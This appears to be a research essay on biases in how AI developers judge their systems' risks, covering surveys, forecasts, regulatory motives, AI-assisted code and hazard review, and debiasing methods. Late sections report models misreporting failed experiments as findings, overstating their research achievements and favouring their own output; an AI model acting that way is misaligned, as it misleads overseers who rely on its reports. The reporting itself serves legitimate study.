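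The experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists and industry leaders, so their average doesn't measure what developers think. The institute's summary gives no response rate, and people who agree to make forecasts every month are probably unusually interested in AI. People can also be optimistic about the overall effect and still be seriously worried. Someone who sees an 85 percent chance of enormous benefits and a 15 percent chance of catastrophe could honestly predict a positive effect.

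Pew Research Center has found a similar difference between a wary public and deeply optimistic AI experts, which Pew's Eileen Yam described in an interview with Wiblin. Other polls also show that the public is uneasy. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64 percent of Americans hold that opinion.

But the public may worry about different harms from those that safety evaluations test for. Job loss was the most common fear among the 51,993 Americans Anthropic surveyed in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Concern also varies with politics. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. Differences in knowledge of AI are unlikely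 to explain a gap that large.

Experts disagree among themselves even more widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, ranging from 0 percent (Yann LeCun) through about 50 percent (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100 percent (Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy). To find out why, Field emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Most had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Of those emailed, 111 (about 10 percent) responded, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

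Field found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others as an agent that may develop drives of its own. Overall, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent also agreed that such risks are generally overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry.

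Only about 14 people in industry answered, judging by Field's percentages and averages, so although they seem the most complacent, the difference of 0.3 between them and the academics could easily be chance. They were also the group least likely to think that safety work wastes time. The safety researchers' answers differ far more from the rest, though only seven or eight of them answered.

Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Only 21 percent of respondents knew at least fairly well the term *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Of those who knew another safety term well, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others.

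The pattern fits Field's explanation, but the cause could also run the other way, since people who consider the danger far-fetched have little reason to read about it. The connection is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that view. Some of this correlation may come from how Field recruited people. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the survey, and they knew the terms and worried about the risks.

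### Why a gap does not show who is biased

The gap between Anthropic's staff and the public is what one would expect if the staff knew more. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Few members of the public have seen anything like this. Sacher and colleagues found that 59 percent of staff said AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 percent of US adults who use AI at work. These figures are self-reported, however, and the developers in METR's first trial were wrong about whether AI had saved them any time.

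Selection would produce the same gap, because people who expect AI to transform science have more reason to apply to an AI company than people who consider it a passing fashion. Self-interest would also produce it, because the staff's shares are worth more if AI turns out to be very capable.

The predictions are less clear for judgments of danger. A financial interest in selling AI should usually make people play down the danger. Selection could make staff less worried than the public at a company that attracts optimists, but more worried at Anthropic, which drew many of its early employees from the AI safety community. Inside knowledge could either reassure or frighten people.

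A company could separate these explanations by surveying employees on their first day and again a year later. If new recruits already held the staff's usual views, selection would explain most of the gap. If their views changed after they joined, they might have learned something or conformed to their colleagues. Showing the same internal evidence to outsiders would help distinguish the two, since outsiders have no colleagues at the company to please. Even a complete explanation of the gap would not show which group was right.

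### Scoring forecasts against what happened

To show that developers underestimate danger, researchers need to compare their forecasts with outcomes. If a company makes many forecasts with an average probability *p̄*, and a share *f* of the events happen, its bias is

*B* = *p̄* − *f*

A negative value for forecasts of harm means the company underestimated the harm. Suppose a company gives each of 20 models a 5 percent chance of causing a serious incident within a year. It should expect about one incident. Three incidents would be weak evidence of underestimation, because at least three would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time even if the forecasts were accurate. Five would be strong evidence, because the chance of five or more would be only 0.3 percent.

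Checking forecasts against outcomes doesn't work for the worst dangers. If one engineer thinks each release has a 1 in 100 chance of disaster and another thinks it is 1 in 1,000, about 330 releases would have to pass without a disaster before the evidence favoured the lower estimate by 20 to 1. Nobody could score a forecast of human extinction that came true. Companies can instead forecast more frequent events that might precede a disaster, such as an AI agent breaking out of its restrictions or a model reaching a capability threshold, and publish the forecasts before they know the results.

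Existing records of forecasts mostly concern AI's abilities rather than its dangers, and many of the forecasters do not build AI. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) studied 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters. Most of the experts expected AI to reach one critical threshold no earlier than 2030, but it did so in early 2025. In another of the institute's studies, forecasters predicted how well AI would do by June 2025 on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Experts gave probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent to the results that AI achieved, and superforecasters underestimated progress even more.

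The 2026 panel may have repeated the mistake. Its members predicted the length of the software tasks that the best model would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks would take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Within three weeks of the survey's opening, the figure had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase the median expert expected by the end of the year.

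Machine learning experts also erred in the other direction when they predicted a large speedup in METR's first productivity trial. Both mistakes make sense if AI was improving faster on tests than in everyday work. An engineer who makes both might underestimate what a model could do for a determined attacker and overestimate how soon it will replace a colleague.

Some people who warn about AI have revised their forecasts in both directions. *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by a group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is a scenario of rapid progress towards dangerous AI. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), Kokotajlo and two colleagues changed their expected dates for AGI to later ones during 2025, though this made their scenario less urgent. In 2026, Kokotajlo and one of the colleagues moved their dates earlier again. These revisions suggest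 that the forecasters respond to evidence, but nobody can tell how accurate their dates are until AGI arrives.

None of these records shows whether AI developers underestimate or overestimate the chance that their own models will do harm. The experts underestimated what AI could do, which gives some reason to suspect that developers notice dangerous abilities too late. But developers may have seen the progress coming when others did not.

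### Can bias inflate warnings?

Critch argued that biases mainly lead developers to underestimate danger, but biases can also lead them to overestimate it. The conjunction fallacy, for example, can make a detailed story of disaster seem too likely. A scenario in which an AI copies itself to a foreign server, bribes a technician and releases a virus may be more frightening than the general claim that AI could cause a disaster, but it is less likely, because it is only one of the ways a disaster could happen.

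Field tested how experts react to dramatic writing about AI. Each respondent read one of four texts, including a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner and a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and the dramatic account did not clearly change them more than the article did. This suggests that reading one vivid text does little to alarm people who work in AI. But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so Field would probably have detected only a large difference between the texts. Hearing stories from friends and colleagues over several years might also affect people more than five minutes of reading does.

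Group loyalty can strengthen either kind of belief. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report on how Dario Amodei leads Anthropic's staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks. An employee who regularly hears that AI is dangerous, and that Anthropic should therefore build it first, may come to accept both ideas without examining either closely.

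Jobs and funding can also lead people to understate or overstate the danger. Akash, a writer on AI safety, observes in *Akash's Shortform* that many newcomers to the field hope to work at a leading AI company. They believe that a reputation for criticising these companies would stop them from being hired, so most of the strong criticism comes from people who have given up on such jobs. This would make people in the field sound less worried than they are. At an organisation whose donors want to prevent an AI catastrophe, however, an employee who concluded that the danger was small might weaken the case for their own job.

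### Do large companies gain from safety rules?

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay arguing that leading AI companies must slow the improvement of their models. Elon Musk, head of the rival company xAI, agreed within hours, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) argues that the executives wanted to protect their lead. It notes that Anthropic's plans to sell shares had become public the day before, and quotes the former White House official David Sacks, who called the proposal "a regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends the rules to serve its own interests.

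The economic argument is sound as far as it goes. Suppose every developer must pay $20 million a year for safety tests and audits. This is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $40 million. A large company profits from such a rule if

*G* > *C* + *D*

where *G* is the profit it gains because the rule holds back its rivals, *C* is its own cost of complying, and *D* is what it loses by releasing its models later. Audits cost a large company little and delay it little, so the accusation is easy to believe. A real slowdown makes *D* much larger, unless every competitor slows down as well. In that case, the leaders could keep their positions and spend less on racing each other.

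Chinese competition strengthens the suspicion. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big US companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese *open-weight* models erode their commercial advantage. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Amodei's essay proposes controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Both would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But Amodei also proposes a deal with China to ban certain dangerous uses of AI, such as designing biological weapons, and that proposal is harder to explain as a commercial tactic.

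Global Times is Chinese state media, so it has its own interest in discrediting these proposals. Its best evidence is that Anthropic had not slowed down and was buying enormous amounts of computing power. Anthropic would behave this way if it were only pretending to want a slowdown, but also if it sincerely wanted everyone to slow down together and feared being overtaken if it stopped alone.

Other companies gain from weaker rules. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 others signed a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models (Su, 2026, *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Nvidia sells the chips that these models run on. In October, AI founders and investors in San Francisco were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police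 Itself* (2026).

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that AI companies promote safety evaluations and alignment research to steer regulators away from legal requirements and towards voluntary standards. A company could do this while also supporting laws that hurt its rivals. But if critics treat both supporting and opposing regulation as proof of self-interest, no position a company takes could count as evidence against the accusation.

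### When is it fair to discount a warning?

Self-interest is a poor explanation for some people's warnings about AI, because warning has cost them money. Coxon resigned from Anthropic before any shares there had vested. According to a passage quoted in the comments on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Dan Hendrycks, who lobbied for AI safety legislation, gave away about $20 million of shares in an AI company after opponents called them a conflict of interest. Such sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than of accuracy, because the people who give up the most are likely to be the most convinced, whether or not they are right.

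A claim can be true even when the person making it has a motive to make it. Even if Anthropic would profit from restrictions on open-weight models, those models could still be dangerous. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) describes how their popularity exposes the limits of safeguards that a developer controls. People can run an open-weight model on their own computers without the developer watching, and can try to remove its safeguards. Readers can check this without trusting Anthropic or Nvidia.

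Motives matter more when listeners have to take someone's word. How much a warning should persuade them depends on how much likelier the speaker is to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous, then hears a warning from one of three people:

| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the model is dangerous | Chance of warning if it is safe | Listener's new estimate |
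|---|---|---|---|
| An expert with nothing at stake | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| Someone who gains from alarm | 95% | 80% | 12% |
| Someone who loses by warning | 40% | 2% | 69% |

The invented figures illustrate how to discount a warning fairly. Someone who gains from alarm would probably have given the warning whether or not the model was dangerous, so it should barely change the listener's mind, but it is no reason to think the model safer than before. Likewise, reassurance from people who gain from a release is weak evidence if they would call almost any model safe.

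An AI company is harder to assign to a row, because a warning may frighten its customers and invite regulation but may also impress investors with the power of its models. Its engineers also know things that outsiders do not, so ignoring them because they own shares would discard useful information along with the bias. Companies and campaign groups are easiest to believe when they publish all their test results, not only those that support their case.

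## Does working with AI assistants reduce engineers' biases or add to them?

AI models now write most of the code at leading AI companies, so engineers there increasingly judge work they did not do. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated and engineers approved 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) contrasts this with a survey in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had written or significantly helped with 42 percent of their code in 2025. AI models also do some of the research. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in September (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026).

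Working with AI assistants could weaken some biases. People become attached to work they have put effort into, so an engineer may find it easier to discard a program that took a minute to request than one that took a week to write. But AI assistants could also strengthen automation bias, because their code often looks tidy and runs on the first attempt.

Engineers do check AI-generated code. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The reviewers may have become more careful, or the code may have become worse, but in either case a company still would not know how many faults its reviewers miss.

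### Fourteen developers and their assistants

Zhou and colleagues looked more closely at how people judge an assistant's work. They adapted the method of the 2020 study at a software start-up and watched seven students and seven professional developers over video for an hour each. The participants chose their own projects and AI assistants, usually ChatGPT. Of their 2,013 actions, 808 involved an AI model, such as writing a request to it or pasting in its code.

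Two researchers first labelled every action with the start-up study's ten categories, which include fixation and convenience, and settled disagreements by discussion. These categories did not explain which actions developers later reversed, so the team created new ones. It collected 239 biases, mostly from a list on Wikipedia, and worked with a cognitive psychologist to select 90 that could affect someone programming with AI. The team sorted these into 15 groups and relabelled the actions. An action counted as biased if it fitted at least one group.

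By this standard, 48.8 percent of all actions were biased. The rate was 56.4 percent for actions that involved AI (456 of 808) and 43.7 percent for the others (527 of 1,205). The paper's abstract misstates this result as actions with AI making up 56.4 percent of the biased ones. Based on the paper's counts, that share was 46.4 percent.

The most common problem with AI was choosing a quick result over a good one. The second most common was a group of biases that includes automation bias, which accounted for about one in eight of the actions with AI. One developer, who "did not want to deal with HTML", asked ChatGPT for a complete dashboard and pasted in the code without reading it. When it failed, the developer did the same with another assistant and had an error-free version after seven minutes. Another developer trusted ChatGPT too little, dismissing a correct answer after an earlier bad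 one.

As in the start-up study, the labels cover some harmless behaviour, such as thanking a chatbot, which could count as a bias because it treats the tool as a person. Among the actions that involved AI, developers later reversed 29.8 percent of those labelled biased and about 29 percent of the rest, so the researchers could hardly use the label to predict which actions would go wrong. Fixation was an exception, with 43 percent of those actions reversed. Some of the other biased actions may have caused faults that nobody noticed within the hour.

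The researchers could also see which actions involved AI while they labelled them, and they had predicted that AI would amplify biases. Confirmation bias could therefore have affected their labels.

As at the start-up, a single bad decision can lead to a run of biased actions. If every action were independent, the gap of 13 percentage points between actions with and without AI would have a margin of error of about 4 points. If actions came in runs of ten that all had the same label, the margin would be about 14 points, and the gap could be due to chance. Even a reliable gap would not prove that AI caused it, because the developers chose when to ask for help and may have done so when the work was hardest.

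The two studies give little sign that AI makes programmers more biased overall. Using the older categories, Zhou and colleagues labelled 47.1 percent of actions as biased, compared with 45.7 percent at the start-up, where developers worked without AI assistants. Developers reversed 25 percent of their actions in the newer study and 53 percent in the older one. AI may have helped developers avoid some failed attempts, or it may have introduced mistakes that take longer to notice. The two groups also differed in their tasks and experience.

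The assistants may instead have replaced some biases with others. Seven of the 14 developers mostly gave the AI their hardest problems. They tended to expect too much of it and to lose track of its long answers. The other seven kept the hard problems for themselves and delegated routine work. They were more inclined to prefer their own solutions and persist with failing ones. Because each group had only seven people, this is more a hypothesis worth testing than a finding.

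### When a machine drafts the list of hazards

A programmer can run a doubtful piece of code, but nobody can run a list of hazards to find out what is missing. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, examines what happens when safety engineers start from a list that an AI model has drafted. Siddique, an independent researcher in Ottawa, argues that the draft narrows their search in four ways:

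- It suggests which kinds of hazard belong on the list. A draft for a robot that cares for elderly people might cover collisions and broken parts but ignore how someone with dementia could react to a warning signal. Siddique assumes that reviewers can still think of 80 percent of the possible hazards.
- It draws effort towards checking. Engineers can finish checking a list and show progress, whereas a search for missing items has no clear end. Siddique assumes that they keep 30 percent of their effort for that search.
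- It makes them doubt their own ideas. An engineer who thinks of a hazard that the AI did not mention may decide that it isn't real. Siddique assumes that they keep 70 percent of such ideas.
- It encourages managers to shorten the schedule, because the draft took only minutes. Siddique assumes that engineers get 60 percent of the usual time.

The model multiplies these effects, which leaves reviewers with about 10 percent (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6) of their normal ability to find hazards that the AI missed. Siddique chose the four numbers as plausible illustrations and says nobody has measured them in safety engineering.

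The model compares four ways for people and an AI to share the work. Under *machine first*, the AI writes a draft and people review it. Under *independent* work, the people and the AI each make a list without seeing the others', and a lead analyst merges them. Under *clerical* use, people do all the safety reasoning and the AI handles formatting and cross-references. Under *human first*, an engineer completes a list and then asks the AI to look for gaps.

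Suppose the AI alone would find a share *a* of the hazards, and each of *k* people working alone would find a share *h*. If reviewers keep a fraction *m* of their normal ability after seeing the draft, the expected share of hazards found under machine first is

*a* + (1 − *a*)[1 − (1 − *mh*)ᵏ]

The reviewers keep everything that the AI found, and each has a chance *mh* of catching any hazard that it missed. For independent work the expected share is

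1 − *rb* − (1 − *r*)(1 − *h*)ᵏ(1 − *a*)

Here *r* describes how strongly the analysts' errors are linked, and *b* is the chance that they all share a blind spot. Siddique sets *r* at 0.3 and *b* at 0.4, so they all miss the same 12 percent of hazards.

With *a* = 0.65 and *h* = 0.85, Siddique reports that machine first finds 68 percent of the hazards and independent work 88 percent. But this comparison gives machine first one person on a shortened schedule, and independent work three people with full time. The same formulas allow a fairer comparison:

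| People | Machine first, 60% of the time | Machine first, full time | Independent, full time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 70% | 84% |
| 3 | 73% | 78% | 88% |

With equal staff and equal time, independent work still wins, but by 14 points for one person and 10 for three, not by 20.

The formula for independent work is also flawed. It gives 84 percent for a person who finds 85 percent of the hazards alone, although adding the AI's list cannot reduce the number found. Siddique subtracts 12 percent for shared blind spots from the merged result, but not from the figure for the lone engineer or the results of the other three orders. This makes small differences between the four orders meaningless. For instance, Siddique's figures of 84 percent for clerical use and 90 percent for human first cannot establish that human first is better than independent work.

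A simpler comparison avoids the guessed numbers for the four effects. One reviewer with an AI draft does at least as well as the same engineer alone if

*m* ≥ (*h* − *a*) ÷ [*h*(1 − *a*)]

With the values above, the reviewer must keep at least 67 percent of their normal ability to find what the AI missed. If the AI improves enough to find 80 percent of the hazards, the reviewer needs to keep only 29 percent of that ability. Once the AI is as good as the engineer, the draft cannot make the result worse, however little effort the reviewer makes.

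In these results, the effect of an AI tool depends partly on how capable it is, contrary to Siddique's claim that it depends entirely on how people use it. If the AI found 95 percent of the hazards, machine first would find slightly more than 95 percent and human first about 92 percent, because Siddique assumes that engineers reject some of the AI's good suggestions. The paper also miscalculates how capable an AI must be for machine first to match a lone engineer. It reports 74 percent, but its own formula gives about 84 percent.

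So the best order of work depends on how good the AI is at the job, which is hard to judge without a complete list of hazards to check its work against. An engineer may overrate an assistant, as developers did in METR's first trial. Siddique also cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. However, the consultants were not looking for hazards and used a model from 2023 or earlier.

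Siddique proposes an experiment in which safety engineers analyse the same system under each order of work. An AI company could run such an experiment on a model it released years ago, whose faults have since become known. Some engineers would list possible harms from scratch, and others would start from an AI draft. Counting the known faults each group missed would give a direct estimate of *m*. Until someone runs such an experiment, the case for making a list before opening the AI's draft rests mostly on the general evidence for independent first estimates.

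### Do AI models avoid these biases?

An AI model has no shares or promotion at stake, so a company that distrusts its engineers' judgment might let a model make more of the judgments. But models learn from text that people wrote, and they may have absorbed the habits of reasoning in it.

In *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?*, Sovrano, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested AI for cognitive biases using pairs of software dilemmas. Both versions of a dilemma describe the same facts and offer the same two options, but one includes a cue that favours the worse option. For confirmation bias, the cue can be a remark that this option worked on an earlier project. For hindsight bias, the AI is told how a decision turned out and then has to judge whether the decision was appropriate regardless of the outcome.

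The researchers wrote 16 pairs by hand and used AI models to expand them to about 2,400. They translated each version into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, to check that the cue did not change the right answer. Three experts checked a sample of 120 and judged almost all of the dilemmas sound.

All six models in the test sometimes changed their answer when a biasing cue appeared. Across the eight biases, the rate ranged from 5.9 percent of cases for anchoring to 35.3 percent for hindsight. It reached 49 percent on the more complex tasks. The rate for confirmation bias rose the most, by 34 percentage points from the simplest dilemmas to the most complex. These rates probably overstate the effect of the cues a little, because a model might change some answers after any rewording.

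The hindsight result matters for safety reviews. If a company asks a model whether releasing an earlier system was the right decision, and mentions that nothing went wrong, the model may approve of the decision because of its outcome. NASA's managers took similar reassurance from 24 successful shuttle flights.

Instructions can reduce the problem. Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli (2026), in *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering*, gave the same six models different instructions and recorded how often the cue changed their answers:

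| Instruction to the model | Answers changed by the cue |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| Reason step by step | 16.1% |
| Avoid cognitive biases | 10.3% |
| Avoid biases, and act as an unbiased engineer | 8.3% |
| Avoid biases, and first state the relevant good practice | 6.3% |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning, a popular way to get better answers, seems to have made the bias worse. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that a biased cue can skew the whole chain of reasoning. Stating good practice first halved the overall rate, perhaps because it gave the model a rule to apply instead of following the cue. A specific task had also worked better than a warning about bias for the negotiators in the motorcycle case, who were asked to list the weaknesses of their own side.

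The method did not help with hindsight bias and sometimes made it worse. A model that has already been given the outcome may select the good practice that justifies that outcome. On the most complex dilemmas, the rate fell from 17 to 12 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

Both studies used small, cheap models, such as GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama, that are well behind today's best models, which may do much better. Sovrano and colleagues estimated that fully testing one frontier model would cost $3,000 to $8,000, compared with about $500 for the models they used. Neither study gave the dilemmas to human engineers, so they do not show whether engineers or models would give a company less biased advice.

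Even a model less biased than engineers could cause problems if everyone used it. In *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation*, Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025) say that biases from AI systems are potentially more dangerous than those of human design teams because AI biases are "global and systematic". If engineers at ten companies consult the same model, they take on the same errors, and consulting more copies of that model would not remove those errors.

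Göpfert and colleagues also expect people to check less as AI systems make fewer mistakes. A better assistant could then lead to a less safe product. As an invented example, suppose a model's designs contain 100 serious faults a year and engineers catch 90 percent of them, which leaves 10. If a better model's designs contain only 40 but the engineers check less carefully and catch 60 percent, 16 remain.

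### When models judge their own work

Tests of newer models have found other weaknesses that resemble human ones. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing charts and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). It graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two leading models met 65 percent of the criteria on average.

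One of the two, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In a safety evaluation, the same error could make a dangerous model look harmless. An engineer who read only the conclusions would have no reason to suspect a problem with the set-up.

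Epoch AI published a second round in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

When a model relies on its first attempt, this looks like anchoring, and when it prefers its own work, this looks like the attachment people feel to things they have made, but the causes may be different. A model may stop at its first attempt because its training rewarded finishing quickly. It may prefer its own chart because the poor sense of design that produced the clutter also keeps it from noticing the clutter. Whatever the cause, the result is the same for an engineer who relies on the model's assessment of its own work.

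In a study of 20 models by Yang and colleagues, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), more advanced models were no less inclined to favour their own output, and sometimes more so. The size of the effect seems to vary with the task. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that models rating short stories only slightly favoured those from their own model family. Judging fiction differs greatly from engineering, but the result suggests that a company should measure this preference on its own tasks before assuming that it is large.

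Models may also overstate what they have achieved. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", describes a separate test by Epoch AI. Agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Their best efforts produced 15 percent of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

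AI models do much better when an objective test decides what counts as success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known faults of language models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed and tested training methods, keeping what improved the scores on public safety tests. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on a test that the agents had not trained against. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not improve the results.

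The work came from an Anthropic fellowship programme and used an Anthropic model, so the researchers had some interest in a good result. But public tests decided the outcome, so anyone's preferences could influence it less. Chen and colleagues chose tasks with such tests partly for safety, citing an argument that automated research is more dangerous where fallible people have to catch its errors.

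Someone must still write the tests that an AI agent is told to improve results on. In April 2025, OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so an agent told to improve the scores that could block a launch would have had no reason to reduce the model's sycophancy.

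## Which methods help engineers judge their own systems better?

Just warning engineers about bias is unlikely to improve their judgment much. Warnings and reminders did little for the negotiators in the motorcycle case or for the law students. Researchers have had better results with methods that give people practice or change what they do before they reach a conclusion. Most of the tests took place outside AI companies.

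### Practice, counterarguments and premortems

In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge and colleagues tested two kinds of training. Some people watched a video about biases such as anchoring and confirmation bias. Others played a computer game in which they made judgments and got feedback on their errors. The game reduced bias by at least 32 percent on tests taken immediately afterwards and by at least 24 percent on tests two or more months later. The video reduced it by at least 19 percent both times.

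Those tests closely resembled the training. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) used a decision that was not presented as a test of bias. In the study, 290 graduate students worked on a business case modelled on the Challenger launch, and the course timetable determined which of them played the training game before the case. Those who did were 29 percent less likely to choose the inferior option that fitted the hypothesis suggested by the case.

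This is encouraging, but it is one experiment and shares an author with the earlier work. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) reviewed the research and found only one study that tested whether training carried over to a different kind of task. An AI company could run its own check by giving evaluators an old, ambiguous set of test results weeks after a course, without mentioning the course.

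Asking people to look for reasons they may be wrong takes less effort. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence. Telling them to be fair did not stop them from favouring the studies they agreed with. They stopped when asked whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. Listing the weaknesses of their own side has helped negotiators in a similar way. An evaluator who blames a bad score on a broken tool could ask whether they would have checked the tool after a good score.

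Asking people to list more alternatives does not always reduce bias. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, asked people to think of either two or ten ways that a past event could have turned out differently. Those who struggled to find ten became more convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable. A review form that requires ten objections to a release might therefore leave engineers more confident than one that requires two.

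A *premortem* applies the same idea to a whole plan, mainly to counter optimism bias. The psychologist Gary Klein described it in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed badly. Everyone privately writes down reasons for the failure, they take turns reading them out, and the team revises the plan. Critics stand out less because the leader has asked everyone to find problems.

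Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 people evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic, and the premortem lowered their confidence more than the other methods of criticism did. But lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. Advocates of premortems cite a 30 percent gain from experiments by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). Those experiments examined the reasons people gave for an event but didn't test whether the reasons were correct. OpenAI could have run a premortem in April 2025 by asking its staff to imagine withdrawing the GPT-4o update within a week. Someone might have mentioned sycophancy, which the company had already discussed, but this is easy to suppose in hindsight.

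### Separate estimates and scored forecasts

If a senior engineer speaks first, colleagues may anchor on that opinion. Writing down estimates before the discussion prevents this. Suppose *n* estimates each have random error with variance *s*², and any two errors have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average is

*s*²[1/*n* + *r*(1 − 1/*n*)]

If five engineers make independent estimates, each with variance *s*², the average of their estimates has variance 0.2*s*². If discussion raises the correlation between the estimates to 0.5, the variance of the average rises to 0.6*s*², which is more than the 0.5*s*² from averaging just two independent estimates. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all five engineers already share, with or without discussion.

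Discussion can still help once the first estimates are on paper. In the *Delphi method*, people answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, found that Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. For reports to policymakers or boards, Davies and Roy-Stang suggest listing the options in a different random order for each reader, so that the same option doesn't get extra attention from everyone by appearing first. They propose this by analogy with ballot papers and have not tested it on decisions about AI.

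Engineers also need to find out when their estimates were wrong. The *Brier score* measures the error in their forecasts by averaging (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose four of 20 models turn out to have a serious fault. An engineer who gave every model a 5 percent chance scores 0.18, while one who said 20 percent scores 0.16. Engineers get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe, whereas a count of correct yes-or-no answers would be the same for both engineers in this example.

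In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang and colleagues (2016) gave randomly chosen participants in geopolitical forecasting tournaments less than an hour of training. Over four years, the trained forecasters were 6 to 11 percent more accurate than the others. An AI company could ask its engineers to predict a model's score on a hacking test, or whether users will defeat a safeguard within 30 days of release. Engineers would get the answers soon enough to learn from them, but those who predict these results well may not be as good at predicting rare disasters.

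### Fixing the method before seeing the result

Ambiguous data can often support several reasonable analyses. Suppose evaluators have five defensible ways to grade a model that ought to fail, and each has a 20 percent chance of passing it by mistake. If the five were independent, at least one would pass the model 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Evaluators who try several and keep the one that seems most sensible may never notice that it seems sensible partly because they like the result.

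Physicists use *blind analysis* to keep their expectations from influencing their results. For example, they may add a secret number to the result and remove it only after they have settled which data to exclude and how to correct for errors. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) recommended the practice to other sciences in *Blind Analysis*. The method has a clear rationale and a long record in physics, but the evidence for it comes mostly from that experience, not from randomised comparisons of blind and open teams.

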